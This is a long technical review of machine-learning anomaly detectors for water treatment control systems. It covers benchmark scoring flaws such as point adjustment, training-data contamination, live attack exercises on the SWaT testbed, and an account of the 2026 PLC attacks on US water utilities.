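| LSTM autoencoder | error in rebuilding 30 readings in a row | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | density compared with nearby readings | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detection | angles to nearby readings | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | error in rebuilding one reading | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to similar readings | 0.85 | 0.65 |
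| One-class SVM | boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis | error in rebuilding from a few linear patterns | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | number of random splits needed to isolate it | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The five detectors with the best scores on clean data also lost the most when attack readings were mixed into the training data. A contamination of 1%, or roughly 46 minutes of attack readings, halved the F1 of the LSTM autoencoder and cut that of the three neighbour-based methods by more than half. These three methods check whether the training data contains anything similar to a new reading, so a few attack readings in that data can make later readings from the same attack look normal. Principal component analysis and the isolation forest summarise the training data as a whole, so a small addition hardly changes them. Noise made little difference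 to any detector, though the team tried only one modest level.

The losses may be larger than a plant would see with a new attack. For every detector in the table except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the recording at random, so readings from the same attack, sometimes only a second apart, could end up in both the contaminated training data and the test data. Contamination would be less likely to hide an attack unlike any in the training data. The random split probably inflates the clean scores as well, because neighbouring seconds of normal operation are almost identical. The whole experiment used one dataset.

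Ozbek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers who knew how a detector worked could sometimes hide from it.

They didn't test any defences, but they recommend that plants control the integrity of their training data and that engineers consider contamination when choosing a detector. They favour principal component analysis and the one-class SVM, which score about 0.07 below the best detector on clean data but lose little when the training data is contaminated, and which train in seconds. That is probably a good trade for a plant that can't be sure its archived data is clean.

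## Point adjustment, the scoring rule that inflated reported results

GDN scored an F1 of 0.81 on SWaT. Anomaly Transformer, a neural network published in 2022, scored at least 0.94 on the same recording, but that score uses point adjustment, a rule that counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. With point adjustment, GDN scores 0.935, and a detector that flags readings at random scores 0.97.

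### The case for counting one alarm as enough

The rule comes from monitoring web services. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018) introduced Donut, a detector for the business figures of a large internet company, recorded once a minute. The paper argues that operators don't care how many individual readings a detector flags, and that an alert anywhere in an anomaly is good enough "if the delay is not too long". An engineer already dealing with an outage doesn't need a second alert a minute later.

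The Donut paper illustrates the rule with ten readings that contain two anomalies of three readings each. The detector flags two readings of the first anomaly, none of the second, and two normal readings. Its F1 is 0.40. Point adjustment counts the third reading of the first anomaly as detected too, which raises F1 to 0.55.

The rule did limited damage in this original setting. In one of the three Donut datasets, only 0.41% of the readings were anomalous. A random detector that flagged 1% of all readings couldn't have scored above 0.45 there, even with adjustment, because its false flags would have outnumbered the anomalous readings by more than two to one. The Donut paper also reported how late the alerts came, so readers could judge whether the delay was acceptable.

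*Beyond Sharing* (2023) makes the same argument about operators and applies the rule to SWaT and WADI. It adds a stricter version in which an alarm counts only if it comes within the first k readings of the anomaly.

Sehili and Zhang (2023), in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, accept that one alarm can be enough to detect an attack, but argue that the attack should then count as one success. With one reading per second, point adjustment counts a detected ten-minute attack as 600 successes, while each falsely flagged reading counts as one error.

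### How random flags reach an F1 of 0.96

Suppose a detector ignores the plant and flags each reading with probability p. It misses an attack of L readings only if it happens to flag none of them, so the chance of a hit is

1 − (1 − p)^L

SWaT's test recording has about 449,920 readings, and 54,620 of them (12.14%) fall within attacks. We assume for simplicity that every attack lasts 600 seconds, with one reading per second. A detector that flags each reading at random with probability p = 0.01 then has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.99^600) of flagging at least one reading in a given attack.

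| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack readings counted as detected | 546 | 54,489 |
| Attack readings counted as missed | 54,074 | 131 |
| False flags | 3,953 | 3,953 |
| Precision | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 0.998 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The detector is equally useless in both columns, raising a false flag about every two minutes. Shorter attacks would lower its adjusted F1. If they lasted 60 seconds, the detector would catch only 45% of them and score 0.59.

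Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) proved the general case in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. Their detector gives every reading a random score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold δ. It flags a share 1 − δ of the normal readings and misses an attack of L readings with probability δ^L. Moving δ towards 1 removes the false flags, and if L is large, δ^L stays close to zero until δ is very near 1. The adjusted F1 can therefore get close to 1 unless the anomalies are short.

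In experiments with point adjustment, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, higher than any of the seven published detectors in the comparison. GDN came next, with 0.935 and 0.855. On a dataset from computer servers, where anomalies last only 90 readings on average, random scores reached 0.804, and several detectors did better.

Without adjustment, random scores got 0.216 on SWaT and 0.109 on WADI. The SWaT figure is higher than the 0.02 in the table because Kim and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best F1. For random scores, the best choice is to flag everything, which gives

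F1 = 2γ / (1 + γ)

where γ is the share of readings that are anomalous. Any useful detector has to beat this number.

Kim and colleagues also tested an untrained network. With small random weights, it outputs almost zero for any input, so its reconstruction error is about the size of the readings. Many attacks stand out because they push some channel to a high value. Without adjustment, the untrained network scored 0.789 on SWaT, better than five of the seven published detectors. It scored 0.331 on WADI, better than all but GDN, which also beat it on SWaT.

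They kept a limited form of adjustment because SWaT's attack labels include stretches of normal-looking readings, so plain F1 can underrate a good detector. Their method, PA%K, adjusts an anomaly only if the detector flagged more than K% of it. K = 0 is ordinary point adjustment, and K = 100 is no adjustment. The random detector in the table flags about 1% of each attack, so it would get almost no credit at K = 10. On SWaT, the F1 score averaged over all values of K was 0.41 for random scores and 0.88 for a trained network.

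### What point-wise F1 hides

Plain point-wise F1 is much harder to inflate, but on SWaT it mostly measures how well a detector flags the ten-hour attack. The median attack lasts 450 seconds. Sehili and Zhang call the long attack the most anomalous and the easiest to detect. They cite earlier work that shortened it to the median length and found that every detector's F1 dropped significantly.

Like precision, F1 depends on the base rate of attacks. Sehili and Zhang consider a detector that catches 99% of anomalous readings. If it also flags 1% of 10,000 normal readings, its F1 is 0.985 with 5,000 anomalous readings and 0.66 with 100. A detector will therefore score higher on a testbed that is under attack 12% of the time than in a plant that may see one attack in years.

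Recall doesn't measure how early a detector flags an anomaly. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compares a detector that flags the first half of an anomaly with one that flags the second half. Both have a recall of 0.5, though the second may flag it too late to help.

Researchers have proposed several measures to fix these problems. The composite F1 calculates recall over attacks and precision over individual readings. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends it when one warning during an anomaly is enough. The random detector in the table would get a composite F1 of 0.22. Sehili and Zhang's event-wise F1 counts both attacks and false alarms as events, so an unbroken run of false flags is one false alarm. That rule alone would give a perfect score to a detector that flags every reading, so they multiply precision by the share of normal readings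 that the detector leaves unflagged.

Range-based measures look at how well the flagged stretches match the real ones. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a version in which

range recall = average over attacks of [share of the attack flagged × ((L − 1)/L)^(n − 1)]

where L is the length of the attack and n is the number of separate alarms that overlap it. If a detector flags half of a 600-second attack in one continuous alarm, that attack contributes 0.5. If it flags every other second instead, the attack contributes about 0.30. Range precision works the same way, with alarms and attacks swapped. Each attack has equal weight, so a detector that catches only SWaT's ten-hour attack has a range recall of at most 1/35.

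But range recall can be too strict when a detector flags only part of an anomaly, which is the case point adjustment was designed for. A detector that flags only the first minute of the ten-hour attack gets almost no credit, although it would have warned an operator promptly. The composite F1 is probably the better choice when a single alarm is enough to act on, and a range-based F1 when operators also need to know how long the attack lasted.

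### Simple baselines against deep networks

Sarfraz and colleagues scored published networks and some very simple detectors under all three rules. For principal component analysis (PCA), they kept 30 components and used the reconstruction error of each reading, without any history. The WADI figures below are for all 127 channels.

| Detector | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, point-wise | SWaT, range | WADI, adjusted | WADI, point-wise | WADI, range |
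|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.783 | 0.101 | 0.106 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 | 0.560 | 0.209 | 0.219 |
| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 | 0.671 | 0.340 | 0.353 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 | 0.767 | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| One-layer linear network | 0.856 | 0.771 | 0.519 | 0.295 | 0.267 | 0.384 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 | 0.621 | 0.501 | 0.557 |

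The random detector ranks first on both datasets with point adjustment, and PCA ranks first without it. Switching from point-wise to range-based scoring also changes the ranking on SWaT, where GDN goes from beating the one-layer network to clearly losing to it.

Some simple rules do poorly, such as one that flags any reading outside the range seen in training, which scored 0.231 on SWaT, hardly better than flagging every reading.

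Sarfraz and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate each deep network's output, to see what the networks had learned. On SWaT, the linear copy of GDN scored 0.808 against the original's 0.810, and the copy of TranAD scored 0.800 against 0.799. The nonlinear layers therefore did very little for detection on this dataset, even if they improved the forecasts.

Sehili and Zhang had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier with a PCA detector that clips extreme inputs and smooths its scores. Its point-wise F1 on SWaT was 0.810, higher than that of many deep networks and just below the 0.821 they measured for GDN. They also counted the attacks each detector caught, which point-wise F1 doesn't measure. Despite its F1 of 0.821, GDN caught only 11 of SWaT's 35 attacks, with no false alarms. PCA caught 15, with four false alarms.

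Anomaly Transformer did far worse. At the threshold that gave its best adjusted F1 on SWaT, 0.97, it flagged 4,097 readings at nearly regular intervals of about 110 seconds. Of these, 473 (11.5%) fell within attacks, which made up 12% of the recording, so it did no better than chance. An untrained copy of the network got essentially the same adjusted score.

### The defence of deep models

These results discredit point adjustment and the networks that depended on it, but they don't show that deep networks are useless for this task. GDN's designers never used point adjustment, and GDN holds up much better without it than the networks tuned for adjusted scores. In Sehili and Zhang's test on WADI, GDN beat PCA on point-wise F1 (0.567 against 0.374) and composite F1 (0.764 against 0.655). It caught nine of the 14 attacks to PCA's seven, but raised 14 false alarms to PCA's two.

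PCA's lead in the table above also depends partly on how the errors are scaled. Sarfraz and colleagues tried different ways of scaling each detector's errors and reported the best result. With GDN's scaling, PCA's F1 on SWaT falls from 0.833 to 0.756, below GDN's 0.810. But on a 112-channel version of WADI, PCA stayed ahead of GDN with every scaling they tried.

The datasets may be the larger problem. Sarfraz and colleagues found that different detectors mostly catch the same attacks and miss the same ones. If most attacks are either obvious or nearly invisible, even a better model can catch few additional ones. They say that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark, and call for datasets with a wider range of difficulty. A deep network might well outperform simpler methods on such data, but its designers would have to show it. Until then, PCA is the sensible first choice for a plant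 like SWaT, especially as it was among the detectors least affected by attacks in the training data.

### How far the rule survives in 2026

In 2024, Sarfraz and colleagues wrote that almost all recent papers on deep-learning detectors used point adjustment, often without clearly saying so. The rule has since lost much of its credibility. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, an October 2026 survey, says that point adjustment was the main measure in earlier benchmarks and that it severely inflated scores, but finds no universally accepted replacement. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it is still unclear which methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

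Some new work on water plants doesn't use point adjustment. Lee and colleagues report plain precision, recall and F1, and Apartsin and Aperstein also left their scores unadjusted. Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues (2026) did the same in *PhaseNet++*. Their network compares the timing of oscillations across sensors and reached an F1 of 0.91 on SWaT. Their comparison table mixes adjusted and unadjusted scores from older work, and they warn that the numbers aren't directly comparable. Their test is also unusual because it scores whole windows and takes its normal windows from the attack-free recording. About 21% of the windows contain attacks, so flagging every window would give an F1 of 0.34.

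Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, compared OmniAnomaly, an older and widely used deep network, with PCA on data from 28 servers, with 100 runs for each. The two performed about equally well overall, but PCA could do better without point adjustment.

The replacements also have weaknesses. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested how often a random detector could reach 90% of the best real detector's score. A single run did so on at most 11% of the data series under any of the new measures. Reporting only the best of several random runs raised that share sharply under affiliation-F1, which depends on how close in time the alarms are to the anomalies. The detector reached the threshold on a quarter of the series with three runs and on 98% with 41. Scores under PA%K and measures based on the precision-recall curve barely changed on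 nearly all the data. Lyu didn't test SWaT or WADI, but the result favours PA%K over some of its rivals.

### What to check before trusting a score

- Look for point adjustment in the methods section and, if it isn't mentioned, in the code. Sehili and Zhang found a paper that used the rule without mentioning it, and another that compared its own adjusted score with GDN's unadjusted one.
- Work out what flagging everything would score, from the formula 2γ / (1 + γ), and look for a comparison with PCA on the same data.
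- Find out who chose the threshold and how. Like Lee and colleagues, both Sarfraz and colleagues and Sehili and Zhang picked the one with the best F1 on the test data, so a real plant's results would probably be worse.
- Check which version of the data the researchers used. In Sarfraz and colleagues' tests, GDN scored 0.571 on WADI with 112 channels and 0.347 with 127, a bigger gap than most of those between competing detectors. This may be part of the reason that published scores for GDN on WADI differ so much.
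- If a method involves randomness, a single score should be an average over several runs and not the best of them.
- Ask how many separate attacks the detector caught, how soon, and how many false alarms an operator would have had to deal with. *DAICS* (2020) gives most of this for a deep-learning detector on SWaT. It caught 33 of 36 attacks with an F1 of 0.889, and raised 645 false alarms. That works out at 6.6 human interventions an hour, or one every nine minutes.

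## Detectors in contests and live attack exercises

Anyone who builds a detector for the SWaT recording can study its attacks beforehand. They lose that advantage in contests and live exercises, because someone else chooses the attacks.

### BATADAL, a contest on a simulated water network

Seven teams from universities and industry entered the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL) in 2017. The organisers, Taormina, Galelli and colleagues (2018), ran the contest on C-Town, a computer model based on a real medium-sized water distribution network. C-Town has 388 junctions, 429 pipes, seven tanks and 11 pumps. EPANET, a widely used program for simulating water networks, produced hourly values for 43 channels.

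The teams received a year of normal operation and a second recording with seven attacks, only one of which the organisers had fully labelled. The test recording had seven new attacks, which took up 407 of its 2,089 hours. Tanks overflowed or ran low, and pumps started without need or kept switching on and off. Four of the attacks also falsified the readings. In three of those four, operators saw values from the same hour one or two days earlier, so the network appeared to be running normally.

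The score combined speed with correct classification:

S_TTD = 1 − average over attacks of (delay before detection / length of attack)

S_CLF = ½ × (share of attack hours flagged + share of normal hours not flagged)

S = ½ × (S_TTD + S_CLF)

If a team missed an attack, the delay was counted as the attack's full length. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.25, and one that flags every hour scores 0.75. Taormina and colleagues accepted this imbalance because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

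| Rank | Method | Attacks detected | Attack hours flagged | False alarm hours (of 1,682) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hydraulic simulation | 7 | 95% | 5 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Outlier tests, neural network and PCA | 7 | 92% | 69 | 0.949 |
| 3 | PCA | 7 | 84% | 5 | 0.927 |
| 4 | Recurrent neural networks | 6 | 89% | 45 | 0.894 |
| 5 | Physical rules, then an autoencoder | 7 | 86% | 541 | 0.802 |
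| 6 | Control rules, statistical patterns and hydraulic relations | 7 | 33% | 14 | 0.773 |
| – | Flag every hour | 7 | 100% | 1,682 | 0.750 |
| 7 | Random forest, trained on labelled attacks | 3 | 40% | 195 | 0.534 |

The ranking of the fifth and sixth entries is questionable. The fifth raised false alarms in about a third of normal hours. The sixth also caught every attack, with a better score for speed and only 14 hours of false alarms. It lost points because it flagged just a third of the attack hours, which matters little if one alarm per attack is enough.

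Taormina and colleagues point out that the speed score has a weakness too. An alarm five hours into a ten-hour attack scores the same as an alarm one hour into a two-hour attack, although a tank may have overflowed by the fifth hour. The organisers of a 2020 leak-finding contest, the *Battle of the Leakage Detection and Isolation Methods*, judged entries by economic criteria instead.

### Why the hydraulic model won

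The winners, Housh and Ohar, first used the readings to estimate customers' water use at each junction, which the organisers had kept from the teams. They then used EPANET to calculate the flows, pressures and tank levels that this consumption should produce. Finally, they used a classifier to determine whether the differences from the reported readings were large enough to indicate an attack. This makes it hard to hide an attack by falsifying a few channels. For example, if a tank's reported level stays steady while the pumps send in more water than customers could be using, the simulation won't match the readings.

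Conditions in the simulation were also unusually good for detection. The teams received the same model file that had generated the data, and consumption followed a regular pattern. In a real town, consumption varies more, and engineers know the roughness of old pipes and the performance of worn pumps only approximately. The model's predictions would therefore differ from the measurements even when nothing was wrong, so the alarm threshold would have to be higher.

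Even with these advantages, the hydraulic model's lead was small. The PCA entry used no hydraulic model, caught all seven attacks and had equally few hours of false alarms. The random forest was the only entry to rely mainly on labelled attacks, and it came last, probably because it had so few examples to learn from.

*Using Datasets from Industrial Control Systems for Cyber Security Research and Education* (Lin, Verwer and colleagues, 2020) describes a later course at Delft University of Technology in which students worked on the contest problem. The best of 51 student groups scored 0.924, which would have placed it fourth in the contest. The group combined PCA with a Markov model, which learns how likely each state of the network is to follow another.

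### Live attacks on SWaT

A simulated network has no sensor noise, worn valves or lost data. In June 2016, iTrust began inviting outside teams to attack the running SWaT plant in an event called the SUTD Security Showdown. Six teams attacked that year while several academic detectors monitored the plant, according to Antonioli, Ghaeini and colleagues (2017).

*SUTD Security Showdown (S3-17) Event Report* (Furtado, Goh and colleagues, 2017) gives detailed results for the second event, in June 2017. Five teams from South Korea, Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom each had two four-hour sessions to study the plant and two hours to demonstrate their attacks. They could act as outside criminals, disgruntled employees or a combination of the two. They earned more points for controlling the process precisely and for starting with less access, but only if they could undo the effect.

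Four detectors took part, which could raise alarms but not block an attack. WaterDefense, from iTrust, checked design-based invariants inside the PLCs. WaterDefense_Historian checked the same invariants on data from the historian. The other two were commercial products, which the public report doesn't name. The judges counted an attack as detected if a detector raised an alarm attributable to the attack within five minutes.

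| Detector | What it monitored | Attacks on the process detected (of 16) | Attacks on data detected (of 15) | Total (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterDefense | Process, from inside the PLCs | 14 | 7 | 21 (68%) |
| WaterDefense_Historian | Process, from the historian | 14 | 10 | 24 (77%) |
| Product A | Network traffic | 13 | 5 | 18 (58%) |
| Product B | Process and network traffic | 8 | 10 | 18 (58%) |

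The attacks a detector missed depended largely on where it got its data. Three attacks falsified the historian's records while the process ran normally. WaterDefense missed all three because the readings inside the PLCs were correct, but its sister system detected them. In four other attacks, a PLC lost contact with its sensors. Both systems missed all four, because a PLC can keep using the last values it received for a while, and those values break no physical rule. Product B detected all four, in some cases because data reached the PLC at an unusual rate. Product A detected unknown machines on the network but missed an insider who turned a valve by hand.

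Furtado and colleagues recommend using several kinds of detector together. Their figures support this, because the four together must have caught at least 28 of the 31 attacks. But more detectors also bring more false alarms, which the judges couldn't count reliably because the teams launched several attacks at once or in quick succession. An alarm could be correct, false or a delayed effect of an earlier attack. The two WaterDefense systems raised 70 and 49 alarms during two of the teams' sessions, and we can't tell how many were correct.

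The comparison also favoured the organiser's own detectors. iTrust's researchers had refined WaterDefense through extensive experiments on SWaT, whereas a commercial product has to work at many plants.

### Later exercises

The event later became the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown. In 2019, seven teams attacked and ten defended. The best-scoring product detected 30 of 35 attacks in one category, or about 85%, and the runner-up detected 57%. These figures come from marketing material by SIGA (2020), an Israeli company whose system was part of the best-scoring product, although the material quotes the official report. SIGA's system reads the electrical signals of 18 sensors directly, so attackers can't fool it by changing messages on the network. SIGA doesn't report how many false alarms there were.

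The 2020 exercise took place entirely online. iTrust counted 16 outside attacking teams and five commercial defending teams over two weeks. iTrust's *Datasets* page describes the recordings it has released from 2017, 2019 and 2020. The 2020 files list the target, intent and outcome of each attack, so researchers can test new detectors on attacks that outsiders chose.

The 2021 exercise provides the most detailed results for a learned detector on the running plant. *AICrit* (2023) reports on an iTrust detector of the same name. The detector uses neural networks to forecast the sensor readings, keeps a cumulative sum of the forecast errors, and uses decision trees to learn rules that connect sensors with valves and pumps. Its designers used the plant's diagrams to decide which channels belonged together.

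Outside teams carried out 27 successful attacks. AICrit detected 23 of them and raised no false alarms. The paper reports a detection rate of 95.83%, or 23 of 24, because it excludes three of the missed attacks. Two of these were meant to stop the raw water tank from filling but had no effect on the process, so a process detector had nothing to find. The third exclusion is harder to justify. The attackers had disabled the historian, so none of the detectors received any data when a flow reading was then set to zero. An operator would count this as a missed detection, and including it lowers the rate to 23 of 25, or 92%. AICrit missed the remaining attack, in which a pump started before the next tank needed water, because this broke none of its rules.

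From 2023 the exercise grew, and its focus moved away from water treatment. iTrust added a 48-hour qualifying round and a gas pipeline testbed that year. A record 56 attacking teams signed up in 2024, according to iTrust's *CISS 2024* (2024). iTrust's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) still listed testing detectors as one of the exercise's aims.

The tenth and latest edition of CISS held its finals from 14 to 18 September 2026. iTrust's *CISS 2026* (2026) lists 70 registered attacking teams, and finalists had four hours of live access to the testbeds. The scenario involved a port, a power grid and a ship, so the editions of 2017 to 2021 are more useful for work on water plant detectors.

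### What happened when learned detectors met the running plant

Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, describe several years of attempts to use learned detectors on SWaT. In one attempt, they trained a supervised neural network on recordings of both normal operation and attacks. On recorded data, it detected more than 99% of known attacks with almost no false alarms, but failed to detect new kinds of attack.

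*AICrit* reports that the detection rate fell from 99.29% to 1.3% on the running plant, while the false alarm rate rose from 0.002% to 87.14%. The paper attributes this to changes in how the plant operated, ageing equipment and brief glitches in the data. It doesn't report how much each contributed or how many live attacks the test included. Even so, such a large drop shows that an excellent score on recorded data can be almost useless for predicting live performance.

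Raman and colleagues also tested four methods that need no labelled attacks. The figures below are the share of each detector's alerts that were false.

| Method | False share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 35% |
| Isolation forest | 49% |
| One-class SVM | 56% |
| PCA | 64% |

PCA did worst here, although it had the best F1 on SWaT in Sarfraz and colleagues' comparison. The difference may partly be because they chose its threshold using the attack labels. Raman and colleagues found these methods hard to tune on so much data from such different kinds of equipment.

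Forecasting worked better. The team trained a separate neural network to forecast the readings of each flow meter and level sensor, then applied a cumulative sum to the forecast errors. This detected 99.91% of the anomalies affecting those sensors, with no false alarms, and identified the sensor involved. However, separate models don't capture how components affect one another, so they can miss an attack that keeps each reading plausible. The method also doesn't work for on/off equipment such as pumps.

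The team got better results by using knowledge of the plant. They compared one autoencoder for all of SWaT with three that each covered neighbouring stages and six that each covered one stage. The six single-stage autoencoders did best and needed less computation.

### Retraining

During the 2020 exercise, AICrit raised alarms over an acceptable water level in one of SWaT's tanks because the range it had learned was out of date. The level had stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm in the 2015 recording, but operators let it vary between 250 and 1,000 mm during the exercise.

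The inlet valve of the raw water tank caused more false alarms because it had become slower. It took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close in 2015, but 12 to 15 seconds five years later. AICrit had learned how soon the flow should respond to the valve, so it flagged the slower response as abnormal. The alarms reflected a real change in the equipment, but a maintenance engineer would want one alert about it rather than one every time the valve moves.

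Raman and colleagues had the detector ignore deviations that lasted less than a set time, to filter out brief disturbances. They also discarded invalid data packets before these reached the detector. Neither measure helps when a valve has become permanently slower, so they recommend software that detects lasting changes and starts retraining automatically.

AICrit's lack of false alarms in 2021 depended on such retraining. Before the exercise, iTrust had recalibrated sensors and replaced the ultrafiltration membranes, which greatly changed the readings of a pressure sensor. The designers then retrained AICrit on data from the upgraded plant. *AICrit* does not establish how often a large plant would need to retrain its detector. Retraining too rarely lets false alarms accumulate, while frequent automatic retraining brings back the risk that the detector will learn an attack as normal.

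### Physical models and learned models

Physical models have done slightly better so far, mostly under favourable conditions. The hydraulic simulation won BATADAL with an almost perfect model of the network. In 2017, rules handwritten for the SWaT plant beat two commercial products there. In 2021, AICrit matched the overall detection rate of DAD, whose rules iTrust's engineers had written by hand from PLC code, manuals and design documents. *AICrit* calls DAD the benchmark for the plant, so a learned detector did well to match it. But AICrit also relied on the plant's diagrams, so the tie is little evidence of how well a detector can learn from data alone.

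A detector that learns from data can compensate for a specification that is too loose. *Domain-Based Fuzzing for Supervised Learning of Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wijaya, Aniche and Mathur, 2020) describes an earlier SWaT experiment in which a tank's level never exceeded 800 mm in normal operation, but the PLC used the vendor's specified limit of 1,100 mm. A detector that had learned the real range could therefore raise an alarm up to 300 mm sooner. The best learned detectors in that experiment found almost all the attacks, and found them earlier than the specification-based method. However, the researchers had designed those attacks themselves. Wijaya and colleagues also designed the attacks in their own tests, where the best supervised detectors raised few or no false alarms.

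The tank whose range widened in 2020 shows the opposite risk. A learned limit is tighter because it is based on how operators have run the plant so far, so it produces false alarms when they run it differently. A mass balance still holds after such a change. For a new detector, it makes sense to write down the physical relations engineers know well and learn only the rest from data.

### From SWaT to a full-size plant

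A live exercise tests the whole chain from sensor to alarm, so it can reveal that one failure of the historian could cut off data to every detector at once. Researchers working from the 2015 files would not have found this, because the data always arrives in a recording. *AICrit* recommends spreading detectors across several data sources for this reason. In a live exercise, attackers can also respond to what they find at the plant, and in 2021 they earned extra points for getting past the detectors. Recovery in the 2021 exercise was slow because, after an attack, staff had to reset the network, restore the PLCs' programs and return equipment to automatic control by hand.

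However, a live exercise is a poor measure of how many false alarms a plant would have in ordinary operation. In 2021, ten teams had five hours each, for a total of 50. A detector that raises an average of one false alarm a day would raise none in 50 hours about one time in eight. A plant would need months of ordinary operation, including changes in demand, cleaning and repairs, to find out whether AICrit's record would continue. It would also have to run the detector without special preparation, whereas iTrust knew the date of the exercise and retrained AICrit shortly before it.

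Plant size may matter as well. SWaT produces about 7,200 gallons of water a day, while Raman and colleagues have in mind plants that produce 100 million gallons a day. A large plant has more equipment that can age or change, and it can't stop for an experiment. Organisers also have to protect the testbed from permanent damage. SIGA's 2019 list includes one attack that the team didn't carry out because it would have damaged the system.

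In 2021, infrastructure operators and regulators spent a week defending the testbeds, but they expected attacks and weren't running their own plants. An operator at a waterworks may get one alarm after weeks of quiet and has to decide whether it means an attack, a broken sensor or a detector that needs retraining. In the 2017 event, Product A could identify an intruder's machine on the network, but the three detectors that monitored the process couldn't distinguish an attack from an equipment fault.

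## The 2026 attacks on water utilities in the United States

Operators at dozens of American water systems had to make that decision in July 2026, when pumps stopped and PLCs dropped off the network within a few days. US agencies had been warning of similar attacks since the spring. The public accounts mention no machine-learning detector at any affected utility, so this section's discussion of detectors is analysis based on the effects that victims reported.

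### The Unitronics attacks of 2023

In November 2023, hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers began attacking Israeli-made Unitronics PLCs and their operator displays. The FBI and its partner agencies link the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. At the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the hackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. ITPro's *Cyber risk to the UK's water network, NCSC warns* cites CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as saying that a water facility took the attacked system offline and switched to manual operation, with no known risk to the water.

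People could notice these attacks without a detector because the displays read "You have been hacked, down with Israel". The group also replaced the programs on some PLCs with its own code, which was harder to notice. The agencies wrote in 2026 that they were still finding this code.

### The April advisory and its July update

On 7 April 2026, the FBI and other US agencies published a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The agencies assess that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting PLCs at water utilities, energy companies and local governments since at least March 2026. The hackers changed the PLCs' programs and the values on operators' screens. Some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. The advisory also reports that the 2023 campaign compromised at least 75 devices.

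An update to the advisory on 22 July reported that the hackers' changes had also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without any warning to the operators. At one victim, the altered program still ran the downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The advisory doesn't name the victim or its industry, so it may not have been a water plant.

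### The wave of late July

The next attacks began within days. Minnesota dated the attacks on its systems to 26 and 27 July, according to TechInformed, and utilities in other states soon reported the same trouble. On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency reported in a notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), that at least seven states were affected. The hackers had changed the PLCs' passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out and cut off monitoring.

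By early August, at least 12 states had reported cyberattacks on water systems, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports attacks on 30 facilities in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. Attacks continued in Colorado in August, and the governor's office blamed foreign hackers, according to iTnews' *Foreign hackers targeted Colorado water systems in August*.

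The first national figure came in late August, when CISA said it had observed malicious activity against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives the number as utilities in its headline, but one utility can have several exposed systems. The figure also covers every targeted system, whether or not the hackers did any damage.

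The country has more than 150,000 water and wastewater treatment systems, as McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* Even if every target in CISA's count belonged to a different system, fewer than one in a thousand systems were attacked in July. A detector at a typical utility would most likely have had no attacks to detect that month, so any alarm it raised would have been false.

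### Who was responsible

The joint advisory attributes the program changes and false displays to Iranian-affiliated hackers. The notices of 30 July do not identify the attackers. A day later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, citing several US officials, that intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit in Minnesota. As of 12 August, the government had still not officially attributed the attacks, according to McLaughlin, and neither Iran nor CyberAv3ngers had claimed them.

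Some outside experts were more definite. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), published by the think tank CSIS, calls the attacks Iranian. An expert interviewed by PBS suspected Iran on circumstantial evidence: the agencies had just warned of Iranian attacks on the same kind of equipment, the hackers wanted disruption rather than money, and Iran had done this before. The effects also differed, since most July victims reported lockouts, while the joint advisory describes altered programs. But at least one July victim found altered programs as well.

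The latest evidence is *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to IntelFusions' summary, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), CyberAv3ngers prepared for 18 months and targeted water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The Unit 42 report strengthens the case against Iran, but it comes from a company, and the summary mostly describes the altered programs and false displays that the agencies had already attributed. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally attributed the July lockouts.

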